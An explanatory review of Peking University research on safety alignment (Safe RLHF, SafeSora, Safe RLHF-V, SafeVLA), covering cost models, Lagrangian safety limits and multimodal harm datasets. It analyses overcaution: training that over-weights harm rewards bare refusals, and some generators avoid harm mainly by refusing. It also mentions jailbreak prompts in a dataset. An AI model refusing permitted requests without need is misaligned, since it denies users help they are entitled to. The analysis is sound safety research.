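# Align-Anything, SafeSora and Safe RLHF-V: Yaodong Yang's group on aligning models that handle images, video and audio

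## Separate scores for helpfulness and harm in text models

PKU-Alignment is a research team at Peking University that works on making large language models safer. Yaodong Yang, an assistant professor at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, leads the team. Its central idea is to ask human judges separately how helpful a model's answer is and how harmful it is, and to train a separate scoring model on each judgement. The team developed this approach on text in 2023. Three later projects build on training methods that began with text, but go beyond it: SafeSora (June 2024) deals with generated video, Align-Anything (code in July 2024, paper in December) covers text, images, audio and video, and Safe RLHF-V (March 2025) trains models that read images along with text.

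### Learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give responses that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the standard method at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labelers had written, asked labelers to compare several of the model's answers to a prompt, and trained a reward model to predict those choices. Then they trained GPT-3 further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

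The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which one a judge prefers. A reward model R reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the judge's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted chance that one answer is preferred over another is 50% if their scores are equal, 73% if the first scores 1 point higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Training minimizes −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)), averaged over all the pairs, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, most strongly where the reward model has the order wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it, and a score of zero has no special meaning.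 This doesn't matter for ranking answers, but it is a problem for separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

The last step usually uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the response more likely if the score was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. PPO also clips each update to limit how much one batch of responses can change the model. RLHF also subtracts a penalty from the score, scaled by a coefficient β, when the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data.

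Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model and the reinforcement learning can both go. Maximizing reward under the drift penalty has an exact solution: the best model gives each response its old probability times e^(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn that equation around and the reward of a response equals β times the log of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, what is left is a loss on the language model itself:

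−log σ( β log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)] )

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and steadier to train than RLHF. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that PPO and DPO both work regardless of the response's modality, so they can formally be applied to a pair of videos as well as a pair of paragraphs. Both algorithms do need the label to have a definite meaning.

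### Where a single label breaks down

Suppose a user asks how to synthesize methamphetamine, and one response gives accurate step-by-step instructions while the other declines. Two annotators can agree on every fact about these responses and still disagree about which is better, because one is judging helpfulness and the other safety. A reward model trained on such labels learns whatever balance between the two the annotators happened to strike, and nobody can adjust that balance afterwards.

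The methamphetamine case comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the dataset in which the group first judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. More than 70 annotators worked in two stages. They first checked each question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and animal abuse, and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A pair with a harmful question could therefore count as safe if the answer removed the risk. The annotators then ranked the answers to each question by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness, where every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one. The larger release has 361,903 comparisons on each measure. It also has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, because several people labeled each pair.

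To test whether separate labels make the annotators' job easier, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected single overall preferences on responses from their first training round. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall label, against 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The share of labels that passed the researchers' spot checks fell from at least 90% to below 80% under the single label. That is decent evidence that separation helps, but the gain is modest and may not be stable. In BeaverTails, agreement was 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, close to the rate for the single label in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators also had trouble at first with what Dai and colleagues call "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and the team had to write two guides to explain them.

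### A cost model with a meaningful zero

From the helpfulness rankings the group trains an ordinary reward model R, with the pairwise loss above. From the harmlessness data it trains a cost model C, whose score goes up with harm. The cost model's loss has two parts:

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)), for each pair

−log σ(s · C(response)), for each response, with s = +1 if annotators marked it harmful and s = −1 if they marked it safe

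The pairwise part of the loss trains the cost model to rank responses by how harmful they are. The other part pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, which gives the model a fixed point that a reward model lacks. Dai and colleagues interpret this second part as another Bradley-Terry comparison, between each response and an imaginary one with a cost of exactly zero. The cost model put 95.62% of responses on the correct side of zero on test data from the first round, and about 85% in the two later rounds, when the prompts included deliberate attacks by the researchers.

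With a meaningful zero, safety can become a limit instead of one more thing to maximize. The goal that Dai and colleagues start from is to maximize the expected reward while keeping C at or below zero for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot readily enforce a condition on every possible response, so they settle for the average:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

E stands for the average over prompts and the model's responses to them, and d is a safety margin that the researchers choose. They set d to 0 in the first round, so the average cost had to be at most 0, and to 3 in the later rounds, so it had to be at most −3.

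### The exchange rate between helpfulness and harm

A standard way to solve a problem with a limit is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is that price, and training looks for

min over the model, max over λ, of −E[R] + λ(E[C] + d)

Hold λ still for a moment. The term λd does not depend on the model, so the model's part of the problem is simply to maximize E[R − λC]. One point of harm then costs λ points of helpfulness. After each update of the model, λ moves too:

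ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average C + d)

where α is a step size. While the average cost breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and λ grows; when the model meets the limit with room to spare, λ shrinks. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero.

An invented example shows the effect of the weight λ. A user makes a harmful request, and the model can comply, explain safely why it will not help and what the user might do instead, or refuse without explanation. The last three columns of the table give R − λC.

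| Answer | R | C | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 3 | 4 | **3** | −1 | −17 |
| Safe explanation | 2 | −1 | 2 | **3** | 7 |
| Bare refusal | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | **9** |

At λ = 0, harm carries no penalty and compliance scores highest. The safe explanation overtakes it at λ = 0.2, where 3 − 4λ = 2 + λ, and stays ahead until λ = 3, where 2 + λ = −1 + 2λ. Above that, the bare refusal scores highest, even though the explanation's harm score was already below zero, and so counted as safe. Too high a weight therefore reduces helpfulness to gain safety that isn't needed. This is the reason to let λ vary, since it falls again once the average harm score is under the limit.

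A limit on average cost can still allow some harmful answers. In the same example with d = 0, a model that complies one time in five and explains the other four times has an average cost of zero, so it meets the limit. Its average reward is 2.2, higher than the 2 it would get by always explaining. With a margin of d = 1, this model no longer meets the limit, and always explaining becomes the best policy. In real training, the average also covers different prompts, so very safe answers to ordinary questions can offset harmful answers to dangerous ones.

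Later work has tried to provide the missing guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two variants, neither of which fits a reward model, converge to the best solution. Most recently, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a stricter requirement that every version of the model run during training, including those run only to collect feedback, stay within the limits.

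### What the method achieved on text

In 2023, Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, through three rounds of data collection and training. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human judgments, the model's Elo score, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, rose by 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means beating the original model in roughly 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31.

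The team wrote many of the test prompts itself and drew others from the same attack sessions that supplied training prompts, so the 2.45% figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle kinds of attack the team had not thought of. The comparisons between methods are more informative. Dai and colleagues also trained models on R − νC with the weight ν fixed in advance, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, as one would expect from the three-answer example. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the moving λ.

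Ji and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the BeaverTails data, with GPT-4 as the judge and Alpaca-7B as the baseline. The model trained with separate labels had a win rate of 85.57% on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness, while a model trained on a single mixed ranking had 65.07% and 68.64%. The second model also lacked the moving λ, so the gap of about 14 to 20 points cannot be attributed to the labels alone. In a cleaner test, they kept λ but replaced the cost model with classifiers for the 14 harm categories, and the better of two versions reached only 74.00% and 64.50%. Knowing which of two answers is more harmful evidently helps training more than knowing which harm categories they fall into.

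### Beyond text

These equations aren't specific to text, so R and C can score images or videos as long as people can label them, but the labeling is difficult. Harm can come from combining a prompt and an image when neither is alarming alone, such as a question about what happens when you mix two things and a photograph of cleaning products. *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with generated video, where a clip may look innocent until you read the prompt that produced it. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators also focused on different parts of an image and so interpreted it differently, which made consistent safety labels hard to get.

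Refusal is the harder problem. A language model can turn the user down and still write something worth reading, as in the middle row of the three-answer example, but a video generator has no obvious equivalent. SafeSora fine-tuned a video generator and struggled even to define what a refusal would be. Without an answer like the middle row, adjusting λ can only move the model between compliance and an output that is of no use to anyone.

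## SafeSora: human judgements of generated video

SafeSora applies the two separate judgments to text-to-video generation, in which a model produces a short clip from a user's written description. Dai and colleagues believe it was the first dataset of human preferences for this task. It has 14,711 prompts, 57,333 videos and 51,691 comparisons between two videos for the same prompt. For each comparison, people chose the more helpful video and, separately, the more harmless one.

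### Prompts and videos

Real users wrote 44.54% of the prompts. The team copied 5,203 of these from four Discord channels where people use video generators, and took another 1,349, all harmful, from VidProM, a public collection of text-to-video prompts. It produced the remaining 8,159 by adapting text-to-image prompts or writing new ones on chosen themes. Nearly half of all prompts (48.61%) could lead to a harmful video. That is probably a far higher share than an ordinary service receives, so harm rates in SafeSora aren't estimates of harm in everyday use.

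The videos came from three commercial generators (Pika, FullJourney and Mootion) and two open ones (VideoCrafter2 and Hotshot-XL). Many users write prompts with too little detail, such as "Generate a war video", so a language model such as GPT-4 first expanded the prompts for 42.30% of the videos.

Annotators judged each video together with the user's prompt. Dai and colleagues give the example of a clip of a man holding a syringe, who might be a doctor. If the prompt asked for a man injecting himself with drugs, the clip depicts drug abuse, and a filter that checks only the video would miss that. The guidelines therefore count an innocent-looking clip as harmful if it fulfills a harmful request. By the same logic, a clip that ignores the request will often count as safe.

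### Two stages of annotation

The team hired 28 full-time workers through a data-labeling company. For helpfulness, they first compared the two videos on four aspects:

- **Instruction following:** whether the clip shows the objects, actions and style that the prompt asked for.
- **Correctness:** whether things have the right shape and move as physics requires.
- **Informativeness:** whether anything happens, beyond the camera panning across a still scene.
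- **Aesthetics:** which clip looks better.

Then they gave one overall preference, weighing the four aspects as they saw fit. In a worked example from the guidelines, the prompt describes a cartoon man and woman running across a bridge in a bell tower. One clip is prettier but shows only a man. The other shows both people, though with odd faces, and is the preferred choice in the guidelines.

To judge harm, the workers first marked each prompt-video pair with whichever of 12 tags applied, including sexual content, violence, animal abuse and racial discrimination. Then they chose the safer of the two videos. They gave at least one tag to 23.71% of the pairs, and more than half of those were tagged for sexual content. As in BeaverTails, safe had to rank above unsafe, so the team threw out any comparison in which a worker had called a tagged video safer than an untagged one.

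The workers also chose the safer video when neither had a tag. In one published example, both clips show a woman and a horse covered in flowers and both count as safe, but the label still marks the first as safer. It is hard to see what such a label measures. The team trained on these comparisons along with the rest.

### How the two preferences relate

Overall helpfulness depended mostly on instruction following, with a correlation of 0.85. Informativeness correlated weakly with the other aspects, and sometimes negatively, possibly because the generators of the time made more mistakes when more was happening in a clip. Since the workers judged helpfulness largely by whether a video followed the prompt, one would expect it to conflict sharply with safety whenever the prompt asks for something harmful.

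The measured conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is weak. On potentially harmful prompts, the two preferences pointed to different videos in 53.39% of cases. Dai and colleagues take this as confirmation of the tension that others had reported in language models, but two unrelated preferences would disagree about 50% of the time. The average may hide a strong conflict in cases where only one of the two videos carried out the harmful request, because it also includes cases where both did or neither did. Either way, the figure is a good argument for asking about both helpfulness and harmlessness, because the more helpful video on these prompts is also the safer one only about half the time.

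### GPT-4o as an annotator

Human labels are expensive, so the team tested whether GPT-4o could supply them. The team gave GPT-4o the relevant part of the workers' guidelines and, instead of the video, at most ten still frames, chosen where the picture changed most from one frame to the next. GPT-4o's agreement with the workers was high on harm tags but low on preferences.

Dai and colleagues suggest that a single frame is often enough to choose a tag, since nudity or blood is visible in a still, while a preference depends on how the clip unfolds. Agreement was lower on informativeness, which concerns movement. Yet agreement on preferences fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, as GPT-4o received more frames. If missing information were the whole problem, extra frames should have helped. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, may have been bad at comparing many images at once.

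Later studies mostly support the use of AI judges for obvious harm. In *T2VSafetyBench*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 one frame per second and compared its verdicts with those of human volunteers. The correlation was above 0.8 for eight of 12 kinds of risk, but only 0.602 for disturbing content, which can frighten people without showing any gore. The newest generators also produce sound. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that three recent AI judges all agreed on just 62.29% of clips with sound and sometimes missed harm that came from sound and picture together. Three human experts all agreed on 96.26%, so the team used the experts' labels instead.

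### Models trained on the labels

Dai and colleagues trained three models on the human labels, each taking the prompt and eight frames of the video as input. The moderation model, which classifies prompt-video pairs as harmful or not, matched human judgements 82.94% of the time. The team trained it only on pairs with potentially harmful prompts, of which perhaps half were actually harmful, so this is far better than always giving the same answer. When choosing between two videos, the reward model matched human judgements 65.29% of the time and the cost model 72.41%, compared with 50% for guessing.

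Unlike the text cost model, this one may have no meaningful zero, because Dai and colleagues give only a pairwise loss for it. SafeSora did not train against a safety limit.

### Best-of-N fine-tuning

Instead, the team used a simpler method called best-of-N, which generates several outputs, scores them all, and trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. They applied it to two parts of a video system: the rewriter, a language model that expands the user's prompt, and the diffusion model, which makes the video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

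The rewriter was Llama-2-7B. After initial training on existing rewrites, it produced five new versions of each prompt. VideoCrafter2 made a video from each version and from the original, and the reward and cost models scored all six videos. The rewriter was then trained on the prompt whose video had the best weighted sum of the two scores. To fine-tune the diffusion model, Dai and colleagues ran each rewritten prompt through VideoCrafter2 with several random seeds. They kept the highest-scoring videos and trained VideoCrafter2 to produce them from the users' original prompts.

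Helpfulness scores rose clearly, but harmlessness scores hardly changed. The method may partly explain the small change in harmlessness, because best-of-N can only choose from videos the system already produces. If all six videos for a violent prompt are violent, a violent video goes into the training data. The fixed weighting of the two scores may also have contributed, since fixed weighting had done worse than a λ that was adjusted during training in the group's text experiments. The rise in helpfulness still needs checking by people, because the reward model that measured it also helped to pick the training examples. Dai and colleagues call the method inefficient and say they built it only to check that the data was usable.

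### Safety through failure

To compare generators, Dai and colleagues gave four open models 300 prompts designed to provoke harmful videos. All four tried to carry out the requests, and most of the harmless videos came from models that had failed to follow the prompt. VideoCrafter1 produced fewer harmful videos than its successor, VideoCrafter2, but the researchers watched the clips and concluded that it was mainly less capable. If the harm labels also count such failures as harmless, a cost model could learn to rate videos as safer because they don't follow the prompt.

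Such safety should disappear as generators improve, and Miao and colleagues saw early signs of this in 2024. They tested for harm that appears only over a sequence of frames, when each frame is harmless on its own. Human judges found it in 90.6% of Pika's videos but in less than 5% of those from three other generators, which were worse at continuous movement and change.

Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, tested VideoCrafter2 alongside newer models. The table shows how each responded to openly harmful requests.

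| Generator | Access | Requests refused | Harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | Open | 0% | 34% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Open | 0% | 45% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | Open | 0% | 46% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | Open | 0% | 46% |
| Pika | Commercial | 5% | 52% |
| Luma | Commercial | 42% | 19% |
| Nova Reel | Commercial | 81% | 8% |

The three newer open models produced more harmful videos than VideoCrafter2, which is consistent with the SafeSora finding. Only systems that often refused requests had low rates of harmful videos. If both columns are shares of all requests, about 42% of the requests that Nova Reel accepted led to a harmful video (8 out of 19), which is close to the rate for the open models. Nova Reel's advantage seems to come from refusing requests, not from making safer videos.

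The gap is wider in the 2026 results from Jiang and colleagues. On direct requests, the open model LTX-2 produced the intended harm 96.22% of the time, compared with 31.18% for the commercial Seedance 2.0 with its safeguards on. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, because each request combined at least two of text, image, audio and video, and some of the inputs were harmful. They still make it hard to argue that stronger generators become safe without specific work on safety.

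Jiang and colleagues took some of their direct requests from SafeSora, and other researchers also use it mainly as test material. *VideoEraser* (2025), a method for removing unwanted concepts from a generator, cut the average toxicity score on five SafeSora categories from 72.94% to 37.87%. *FOMO* (2026) uses four categories for a similar purpose. In their comparison of benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues point out that SafeSora covers only text prompts that ask for harm openly. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that this leaves out. It pairs a harmless photograph of two politicians with the harmless instruction to make them hug, which gives a misleading video.

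### What a refusal could look like

Dai and colleagues had trouble with refusals, starting with whether the user should see a blank screen, a written warning or a different scene. A commercial service can block the request altogether, but that gives the user only the bare refusal from the three-answer example.

Later work has mostly tried generating a different scene from the one requested. In *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025), an edited model generates a clothed man when given a prompt for a naked one, and adds a railing when given a prompt for a toddler climbing on a high window ledge. *VPO* (2025) instead trains a rewriter to make the prompt harmless, accurate and helpful.

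Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, change the generator's internal activity while it makes the video. They find a direction in that activity that separates safe videos from unsafe ones, then shift the activity along it during the early steps of noise removal, when the overall scene takes shape. They do this at the network layer that gives the most safe videos while keeping picture and motion quality close to the original. This reverses the roles in Safe RLHF, because safety is maximized and quality is the limit. That limit also guards against the VideoCrafter1 problem, since a generator can't do well just by making worse videos.

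A safe substitute also has to count as helpful, and it may not under SafeSora's labels. One user asked for an evil baby in a bathtub full of blood, which a language model softened to a mischievous baby in a deep red liquid like cranberry juice. Annotators rated the softened video as safer, the original as more helpful, and both as harmful. In the three-answer example, the safe explanation was nearly as helpful as compliance. When helpfulness mostly means following the prompt, a substitute scene is much less helpful than compliance, and a reward model trained on those preferences will tend to score it lower.

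## Safe RLHF-V: training image-and-text models under a safety limit

An image-and-text model takes a picture and a question and answers in writing, so it can explain a refusal, unlike a video generator. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji and colleagues applied the full method developed for text models to these models, including the cost model, the safety limit and the moving λ. They also built a dataset, BeaverTails-V, and a safety filter, Beaver-Guard-V.

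### The BeaverTails-V dataset

BeaverTails-V covers 20 categories of harm, from terrorism to academic fraud. GPT-4 suggested search terms for each category, and people refined the terms and filtered the images that the search engine Yandex returned. An open model then wrote eight prompts for each image, including some jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training). For each of about 32,000 prompts, the team picked one answer at random from several models' outputs and paired it with the answer least similar to it.

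Each pair has one preference for helpfulness and another for safety. Answers also get a safety score from −3 to 3, and harmful ones are graded minor, moderate or severe. Experts graded the images the same way. For example, skateboarding in a public park is a minor case of dangerous behavior, and cliff jumping without safety gear is a severe one.

A refusal without explanation scores 0 for safety, and a refusal with good reasons scores up to 3. This reverses an assumption in the three-answer example, where the bare refusal had the lowest cost and so scored highest at high λ. If the bare refusal and the safe explanation swap costs, they score −1 + λ and 2 + 2λ, and the explanation scores higher at every λ. That removes the incentive to refuse without explanation, but it also mixes the judgment of safety with the judgment of helpfulness. The published instructions for GPT-4o lower an answer's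 harmlessness score for being brief or contributing nothing useful, which are failures of helpfulness.

Ji and colleagues don't report how many of the labels on answers came from people. They defend using GPT-4o as an annotator, and their published instructions for it use the same safety scale, which suggests that it labeled most or all of the pairs. The reward model eventually predicted 86.3% of the helpfulness preferences, whereas human annotators in the text version of Safe RLHF agreed with one another only 69% of the time. Labels that predictable probably came from a single consistent judge, though choosing dissimilar answers would also have made them easier to predict. SafeSora found that GPT-4o was poor at matching people's preferences between videos, which is a reason not to treat its labels as human feedback.

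### How much the images matter

Ji and colleagues argue that images add little in earlier datasets, because the text already determines whether a request is harmful. They mainly compare their dataset with *SPA-VL* (2024), a collection of safety preferences for image-and-text models. They gave two models the prompts from each dataset with and without the images, and GPT-4o judged which answers were unsafe.

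| Dataset | Model | Unsafe, text only | Unsafe, with image | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.3% | 40.1% | 18.8 |
| SPA-VL | Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.0% | 10.8% | 6.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.1% | 23.3% | 19.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.2% | 12.1% | 11.9 |
| BeaverTails-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.9% | 56.5% | 21.6 |
| BeaverTails-V | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.6% | 27.6% | **24.0** |

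The results support the claim well for Qwen2-VL-7B, where adding the image raises the rate of unsafe answers twice as much as in MM-SafetyBench. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the increase is only 2.4 points larger than in MM-SafetyBench. LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of the BeaverTails-V prompts without the image, so many of those prompts are dangerous by themselves. A test with unrelated, harmless pictures would have helped, because adding any image might weaken a model's safety training.

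### The Beaver-Guard-V filter

The Beaver-Guard-V filter checks both the user's request and the model's answer. When it flags an answer, the model writes a new one, and the filter checks again. Ji and colleagues report that five rounds of this improved the safety of the models they tested by 40.9% on average.

Ji and colleagues trained one version on safe and unsafe labels and another on the severity grades. The binary version caught 93% of harmful cases but flagged 47% of harmless ones, a rate they describe as low. The graded version caught 87% of harmful cases and flagged 20% of harmless ones. Meta's Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision filter caught 84% and flagged 71%, but Meta had not trained it on these categories.

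Even a 20% false-positive rate would be high in ordinary use. If one case in twenty were harmful and the graded filter's error rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 cases it would correctly flag about 44 and wrongly flag 190, so about four in five flags would be false alarms. The error rate on everyday questions may well be lower, since the harmless cases in BeaverTails-V come from searches for harmful material.

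### Why λ has a cap

The reward and cost models both start from LLaVA-1.5-7B and use the same losses as for text, with an adjustable weight on the term that sets the cost model's zero point. PPO then trains the model to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing with λ. An additional loss on Align-Anything's instruction data helps the model keep its general abilities.

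With images, Ji and colleagues found this process highly unstable, and simple updates of λ could make the model collapse. They therefore added a cap, which they call a budget bound:

λ(new) = λ(old) + α · (average C − b), kept between 0 and ν

Here α is the step size, b is the limit on average cost and ν is the cap on λ. Suppose α = 0.1, b = 0, ν = 1 and the average cost stays at 2. Each update adds 0.2, so λ goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, then stops at 1.0 instead of reaching 1.1. If the average cost later falls to −1, λ returns to zero in ten updates. Without the cap, twenty updates at a cost of 2 would have raised λ to 4.5, and it would take 45 updates to return to zero. During those updates, training would keep penalizing harm heavily even though the model already met the limit.

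In their appendix, Ji and colleagues instead give the logarithmic update from the text method, without a cap. On the same numbers it starts more slowly, with λ going from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.62 and 0.70. But each step depends on λ itself, so growth speeds up. If the cost stayed at 2, λ would be near 5 after ten updates and above 160 after twelve. Real training would use smaller steps and the cost would normally fall, but the arithmetic shows how an uncapped λ could grow far too large. In the published training curve, λ rises to its cap, stays there, oscillates and finally drops to zero. A logarithmic update can never reach zero, so they probably ran the capped rule.

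The cap also weakens the limit. An uncapped λ keeps rising until breaking the limit no longer raises the model's score. With a cap of 1, an answer that is 6 points more helpful and 5 points more harmful than the safe alternative still scores higher, however long training continues.

### Results on three models

Ji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested each on five sets of prompts. GPT-4o compared each model's answers after training with its answers before training. The table gives average win rates over the five sets.

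| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

Safety and helpfulness improved for every model on every test set. On average, safety was about 18 points above the 50% baseline and helpfulness about 22 points above it, well short of the headline gains of 34.2% and 34.3%. As a share of the baseline, the average gains are about 37% and 44%, which don't match the headline figures either. The closest match is LLaVA-1.6 alone, with relative gains of 33.4% and 34.3%.

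These gains are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and GPT-4o probably supplied the training labels too. In one published example, a user shows a picture of a laptop surrounded by padlocks and asks how to get past the security measures. The original model mentioned phishing and malware, while the trained model recommended strong passwords and two-factor authentication. GPT-4o rated the second answer both safer and more helpful, though it noted that the answer did not directly address the question. SafeSora's annotators mostly equated helpfulness with following the prompt, so they might well have disagreed that the second answer was more helpful.

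Models that Ji and colleagues trained for safety alone were often much safer than those trained with Safe RLHF-V. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5 had a safety win rate of 0.957 after safety-only PPO, against 0.579 after Safe RLHF-V. Even safety-only DPO beat Safe RLHF-V on safety in all five test sets for that model. These results are consistent with the goal of Safe RLHF-V, which is to make a model as helpful as possible within a safety limit. On the VLGuard test set, the model scored only 0.585 on helpfulness after safety-only PPO, against 0.793 after Safe RLHF-V. But a safety win rate only measures which of two answers is safer, not how many of the trained model's answers are still harmful, which readers would need to know to judge a safety limit.

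The case for adjusting λ during training is stronger. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B with λ fixed at several values and found that the results depended heavily on the value. At the extremes, some models produced gibberish. When λ was adjusted during training, both win rates ended near 70% regardless of its initial value. A well-chosen fixed value might work as well, but researchers would have to find it first.

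The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model matched 82.2% of the labels, while the cost model matched 54.5%, barely better than guessing. The cost model reached 79.3% with 15,000 pairs and 80.4% with 30,000. With 30,000 pairs, it also put 89.7% of answers on the correct side of zero. In SafeSora, the cost model was more accurate than the reward model, so harm is not always harder to learn.

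### What the limit guarantees

Ji and colleagues' stated goal is a cost of zero or less for every answer to every prompt, but their training loop, like the text method's, controls only the average cost.

When a safety limit applies to the average cost, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a safe answer with a cost of −10 and an unsafe one with a cost of 5 average −2.5, which meets the limit. They also trained a language model under an average limit. Its average cost was already below zero at the start, but nearly half its answers were unsafe, and the training did not make it safer.

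To fix this, Safe RLHF-V replaces C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two answers now count as 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5, which shows the violation. In practice, the algorithm scores safe answers only on helpfulness and applies the harm penalty to unsafe ones. The penalty weight never falls, though it too has an upper bound.

Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on Alpaca-7B. Safe RLHF lowered the average cost to −12.50, far below the limit, yet the cost model still rated 9.42% of the answers unsafe. The new method reduced that share to 3.92%, and helpfulness rose. On a separate set of prompts, GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe, 51.16% for Safe RLHF and 72.03% for the new method. Both evaluations show a large improvement, but in neither does the new method come close to making every answer safe.

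Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed and apply a penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough λ keeps the violation below any chosen size. For example, if rewards stay within ±10, λ = 100 limits the violation to 0.1. They acknowledge that the guarantee is still about the average. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, their penalty would be zero.

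Pandit and colleagues also criticize the cost model. Five answers to one prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero because other answers are safer. BeaverTails-V has one comparison and two labels per prompt, so this should be less of a problem there. Their other criticism is that the text cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, a reply told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith, and the model rated the reply unsafe. It is not known whether the image-and-text cost model has the same weakness.

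### Whether it was the first

Ji and colleagues call Safe RLHF-V "the first multimodal safety alignment framework", including in the version published at NeurIPS 2025. As worded, the claim is too broad. In June 2024, *SPA-VL* presented 100,788 preference samples for image-and-text models and used them to train models with both DPO and PPO. However, its labels combine harmlessness and helpfulness in one preference, so they provide no separate signal for a cost model. Dai and colleagues published SafeSora's separate judgments the same month, but these were for video, and they did not use them to train a model under a safety limit.

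Safe RLHF-V is still the first, in a narrower sense, to combine separate labels with a safety limit for models that read images and answer in text. Answering in text matters here because Yang's group had already used a limit on models that read images and text and then move a robot. That work, *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), was posted on March 5, 2025, shortly before Safe RLHF-V.

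### From answers to robot actions

SafeVLA trains vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a plain-language instruction such as "find a bed" and output a robot's movements. The reward comes from completing the task. The cost goes up by 1 each time the robot breaks a safety rule, for example by hitting an obstacle it saw earlier, knocking over fragile objects or touching a lit stove. The simulator detects these events, so training requires no preference pairs or learned cost model.

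Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that an existing method, FLaRe, reached when trained for task success alone. They trained robots in simulated homes to find objects, pick them up, or do both. Cumulative cost, summed over the three tasks, was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and the success rate rose from 78% to 81%, a relative gain of 3.85%. As in Safe RLHF-V, adjusting λ during training worked better than using fixed penalties. When the team made the tasks impossible, FLaRe's robot kept colliding with things and averaged a cost of 71.68, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA's.

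The training scenes also mattered. Training with the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes without the hazards raised cost on the object-finding task from 1.854 to 5.01 and lowered success from 86.5% to 64.5%. The only evidence outside simulation is a demonstration on one physical robot, without success or collision rates.

Costs in SafeVLA never go below zero, so a very cautious run cannot cancel out another run's cost, as an answer with a cost of −10 can. But the limit can still allow several violations in one run if another has none, and even one collision may be too many for a robot. *VLSA* (2025) raises a related objection, that after training nothing explicitly stops the robot from crossing a safety boundary.

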